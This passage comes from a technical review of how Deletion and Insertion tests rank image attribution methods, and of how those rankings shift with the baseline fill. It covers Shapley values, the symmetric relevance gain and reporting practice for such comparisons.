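*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the analysis to additive models, in which each input contributes separately and possibly nonlinearly. The best order still ranks inputs by how much the score changes when each one moves from its own value to the baseline. Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, produce this ranking. The result also holds for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. For these models, Integrated Gradients finds the best order too, provided the function is smooth. These results assume that the attribution method uses the same baseline as the test.

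On an additive model, Deletion and Insertion with the same baseline always add up to the same total:

Deletion + Insertion = n × (f(x) + f(baseline image))

Any change of order that improves one score improves the other by the same amount, so the two tests rank attribution maps identically.

The effect of one image region on a neural network's score can depend on which other regions are visible, so the effects are not additive. In an example adapted from Hama and colleagues, restoring region A alone raises the score from 0 to 3, B alone to 2, and C alone to 1. A and B share some evidence, so restoring both raises the score to 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25 for A, 1.25 for B and 1 for C, so the order is A, B, C.

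| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 11 |
| A, C, B | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 |

The Shapley order scores better on Deletion, but restoring C before B scores better on Insertion, because B adds little once A is visible. The two tests can therefore rank the orders differently even with the same baseline and exact Shapley values. In practice the Shapley order may still be good. On two tabular datasets, one on house prices and one on particle collisions, Hama and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had the best overall results, with Integrated Gradients close behind.

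### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using eleven baselines and 14,000 explanations in total. The Deletion ranking changed strongly with the baseline, while the Insertion ranking changed much less. They repeated the comparison on a vision transformer with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. The Deletion ranking was as unstable as before, and the Insertion ranking was less stable than it had been for the ResNet. They suggest that the transformer's architecture and data augmentation explain the difference, but they did not test this.

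In an additive model, the Deletion and Insertion rankings would always change together, so the gap in the ResNet result must come from interactions between regions. Picard and colleagues attribute the gap to Insertion's reliance on unfamiliar images and do not consider the steadier ranking more trustworthy.

The rankings are plotted without rank correlations, so it is hard to tell large reversals from swaps between methods with nearly equal scores. It is also unclear how many photographs each method was tested on. The text mentions more than 2,000, but using all of them for 15 methods would require over 30,000 explanations.

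Reversals also occur on single photographs. Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer. On a photograph of a flamingo, RISE won the Deletion test with a blurred baseline but lost with normalised zero. RISE lost with the blurred baseline when they removed the least important pixels first. The winner also changed between photographs even with the same baseline, so a few reversals do not show that the average over a dataset would change.

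Photographs that start with a high class probability can have more influence on the average drop, because a probability of 0.9 has more room to fall than one of 0.4. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which methods do well on photographs the network classifies with high probability.

In a more recent comparison, Møller and colleagues found a stable ranking of three methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They subtracted the Deletion score from the Insertion score, so higher is better. Ra-NEM, their own method, is a second network that learns to rank the pixels.

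| Fill in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order never changes, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with a zero baseline to 0.063 with blur. The baseline is also unlikely to change the order of three methods with well-separated scores. A comparison of 15 methods will usually include several that score almost the same.

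### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues, who propose a remedy for unstable rankings, ranked six attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the ranking in 40 setups, combining five fills, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and two ResNet-50s. Removing the most important regions first, as in Deletion, produced 17 different rankings across the 40 setups, and removing the least important first produced 23.

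Changing the fill reversed Integrated Gradients' rank in a comparison with Saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. With content from random training photographs as the fill, Integrated Gradients ranked best of the three when the most important regions were removed first and worst when the least important were removed first. With diffusion inpainting, it ranked worst in the first test and best in the second.

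The symmetric relevance gain combines the two removal orders. Removing the least important regions first and running the test to the end gives the same images as Insertion, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, so the measure is

symmetric relevance gain = Insertion − Deletion

with the same fill in both tests. Let R be the average score for a random map, which is the R-OMS score described earlier. If the tests track a probability, a perfect map can beat the random one by at most R on Deletion and by at most 1 − R on Insertion. A fill that disrupts the network badly makes R small, so all the Deletion scores bunch together near zero. A mild fill leaves R high and bunches the Insertion scores near one. Adding the two gains gives a maximum of 1 for every fill.

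The measurements fit this explanation. As R rose, the curves of different methods moved further apart on Deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together in the opposite removal order (−0.92). The combined measure reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The standard deviation of LRP's score across the 40 setups also fell, from 0.10 on Deletion and 0.11 in the opposite order to 0.02 on the combined measure.

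Cancelling R makes the scores steadier, but it cannot change the order of the methods, because R is identical for every method in a given setup. The more stable rankings must come from combining the two tests, so that one can separate the methods when the other cannot.

On an additive model, this combination changes nothing, because both tests already rank the maps identically. The three-pixel example gives these values for the symmetric relevance gain:

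| Constant c | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The top-ranked attribution method still changes with the fill colour. Blücher and colleagues' measure corrects for how strongly a fill disrupts the network, but not for which pixels the fill changes most. It therefore can't make the ranking independent of the fill in general, although they conclude that it does.

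### Why the two studies disagree

Picard and colleagues tested the symmetric relevance gain with ten baselines and twelve attribution methods and found it as unstable as Deletion and Insertion. They blame the earlier study's choice of fills, which did not include any that remove a lot of information by their logit measure. The two studies also differ in several other ways:

| | Blücher and colleagues | Picard and colleagues |
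|---|---|---|
| Fills | Mean colour, one colour from the photograph, training photographs, two kinds of inpainting | Ten fixed baselines |
| What each step removes | Whole regions | Pixels |
| Score tracked | Class probability | Logit |
| Methods ranked | Six and a random map | Twelve |
| Sample | 100 photographs | 14,000 explanations |
| Evidence of stability | Seven rankings in 40 setups | A plot of the rankings |

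The number of methods affects how stable a ranking looks. Seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 orders and twelve in about 479 million. More methods usually also means more near-ties, and a swap between any two methods counts as a new ranking. Rank correlations would be a fairer way to compare stability between rankings with different numbers of methods.

The choice of score also matters. Logits are unbounded, so the argument that every fill has the same maximum gain doesn't apply to them. A photograph whose logits change a lot can also have a large influence on the average.

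Blücher and colleagues did not test noise, permutation or Fourier scrambling, and this may still explain part of the disagreement. However, some of their setups were severe enough that a random map beat established methods in both removal orders, so their fills were not all mild. Running the six original methods with noise and Fourier fills added, and nothing else changed, would test Picard and colleagues' explanation directly.

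Both results can be right. Combining the tests made the ranking more consistent across the fills Blücher and colleagues used, but it may not do so for other fills or for more methods. As with ROAD, a more consistent ranking is not necessarily more accurate.

### When the method and the test use the same baseline

Several attribution methods replace pixels while making their maps, so they need a baseline of their own. A method has an advantage if its baseline matches the test's. In the three-pixel example, Integrated Gradients from a black start beats Integrated Gradients from 0.45 when the test uses black (−1.4 against 0.2), but loses when the test uses 0.45 (1.75 against 1.1).

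Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage by computing Shapley values with each of four fills and testing each set of values with all four. The table shows how much lower the symmetric relevance gain was when the two fills differed than when they matched, using 25 regions and the standard ResNet-50.

| Fill in the test | Map made with mean colour | Training photographs | One colour from the photograph | Classical inpainting |
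|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training photographs | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| One colour from the photograph | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Classical inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching version scored best in three of the four rows and was less than 0.002 behind in the other. The pattern was similar on Deletion alone, but no mismatch worsened the score by more than 0.015.

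When the test used classical inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 if they were computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 if they were computed with the mean colour. That difference of 0.07 is large enough to change a ranking. LRP scored 0.35, and PredDiff, which removes one region at a time, scored 0.33 with the same inpainting. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the mismatched Shapley values beat every other type of method.

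A Deletion test in the same paper weakens that reassurance. It replaced removed content by diffusion inpainting, which none of the Shapley versions used, and scored each method by how far it beat a random map. Shapley values made with training photographs scored 0.22, LRP 0.21 and Shapley values made with the mean colour 0.20. These gaps may be too small to matter, but the Shapley values no longer had a clear lead over LRP. The test covers only one removal order, so its scores are not on the same scale as the earlier ones.

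Evaluating an attribution method with the same fill it uses to make its maps does not always improve its score. Brunke and colleagues report that RISE, which makes its maps with normalised zero, had a better Deletion score with blur. This is weak evidence on its own, because blur may lower the network's output faster for any map. The flamingo photograph is stronger evidence, because RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM there with normalised zero but better with blur.

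The advantage can be greater when a method is trained on the test itself. Schinagl and colleagues train their method directly on differentiable versions of Deletion and Insertion. Møller and colleagues train Ra-NEM on a version of Insertion, choosing zero, blur or Gaussian noise at random for each image. Their stability table uses the same three fills, so Ra-NEM's stable first place does not show how it would do with an unfamiliar one. They also report that zeroing 16.8% of a photograph was enough to change a ResNet-50's prediction when Ra-NEM chose the pixels, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this comparison also uses a fill that Ra-NEM was trained on.

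Although Ra-NEM was trained on the test, it came fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in one step, without adjusting it to the model's output for that photograph, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area.

An attribution method and the test that evaluates it can reasonably use the same baseline. Shapley values computed with grey describe what happens when grey replaces parts of the image, so a Deletion test with grey fairly checks whether the method calculated them well. It becomes a problem when a paper uses the result to claim that the method is better than others at finding the pixels the model relies on.

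### What a paper should report

A paper that compares attribution methods should list the baseline each method uses to make its maps, including any fills used in training, next to the baseline used in the test. It should also give the units, since Gradient-Input's order can change with them. The comparison should include at least one test fill that none of the methods has used, and the paper should report when a method ranks first only with its own fill.

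A paper should report Deletion and Insertion scores separately, even if it also reports the difference between them, and should include the score of a random map for each fill. Other settings can matter as much as the fill. When Blücher and colleagues tested Gradient-Input with classical inpainting, it scored 0.05 with signed values and 0.19 with absolute values, a bigger gap than any in the table of matching fills. They also warn that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the setup that favors it most, so a paper should report every fill its authors tried.

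Average scores alone don't show how often one method beats another. Gevaert and colleagues found that most tests ranked methods inconsistently from one image to the next. They recommend comparing two methods image by image with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reporting the share of images on which each one wins. They applied this to DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by how a network's activations differ from those for a reference image, and DeepSHAP, which averages such maps over several references. On most of their measures, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but DeepLIFT won on most images of handwritten digits. Reporting these shares for each replacement baseline would show whether a change in the ranking is consistent across images or the two methods are nearly tied.
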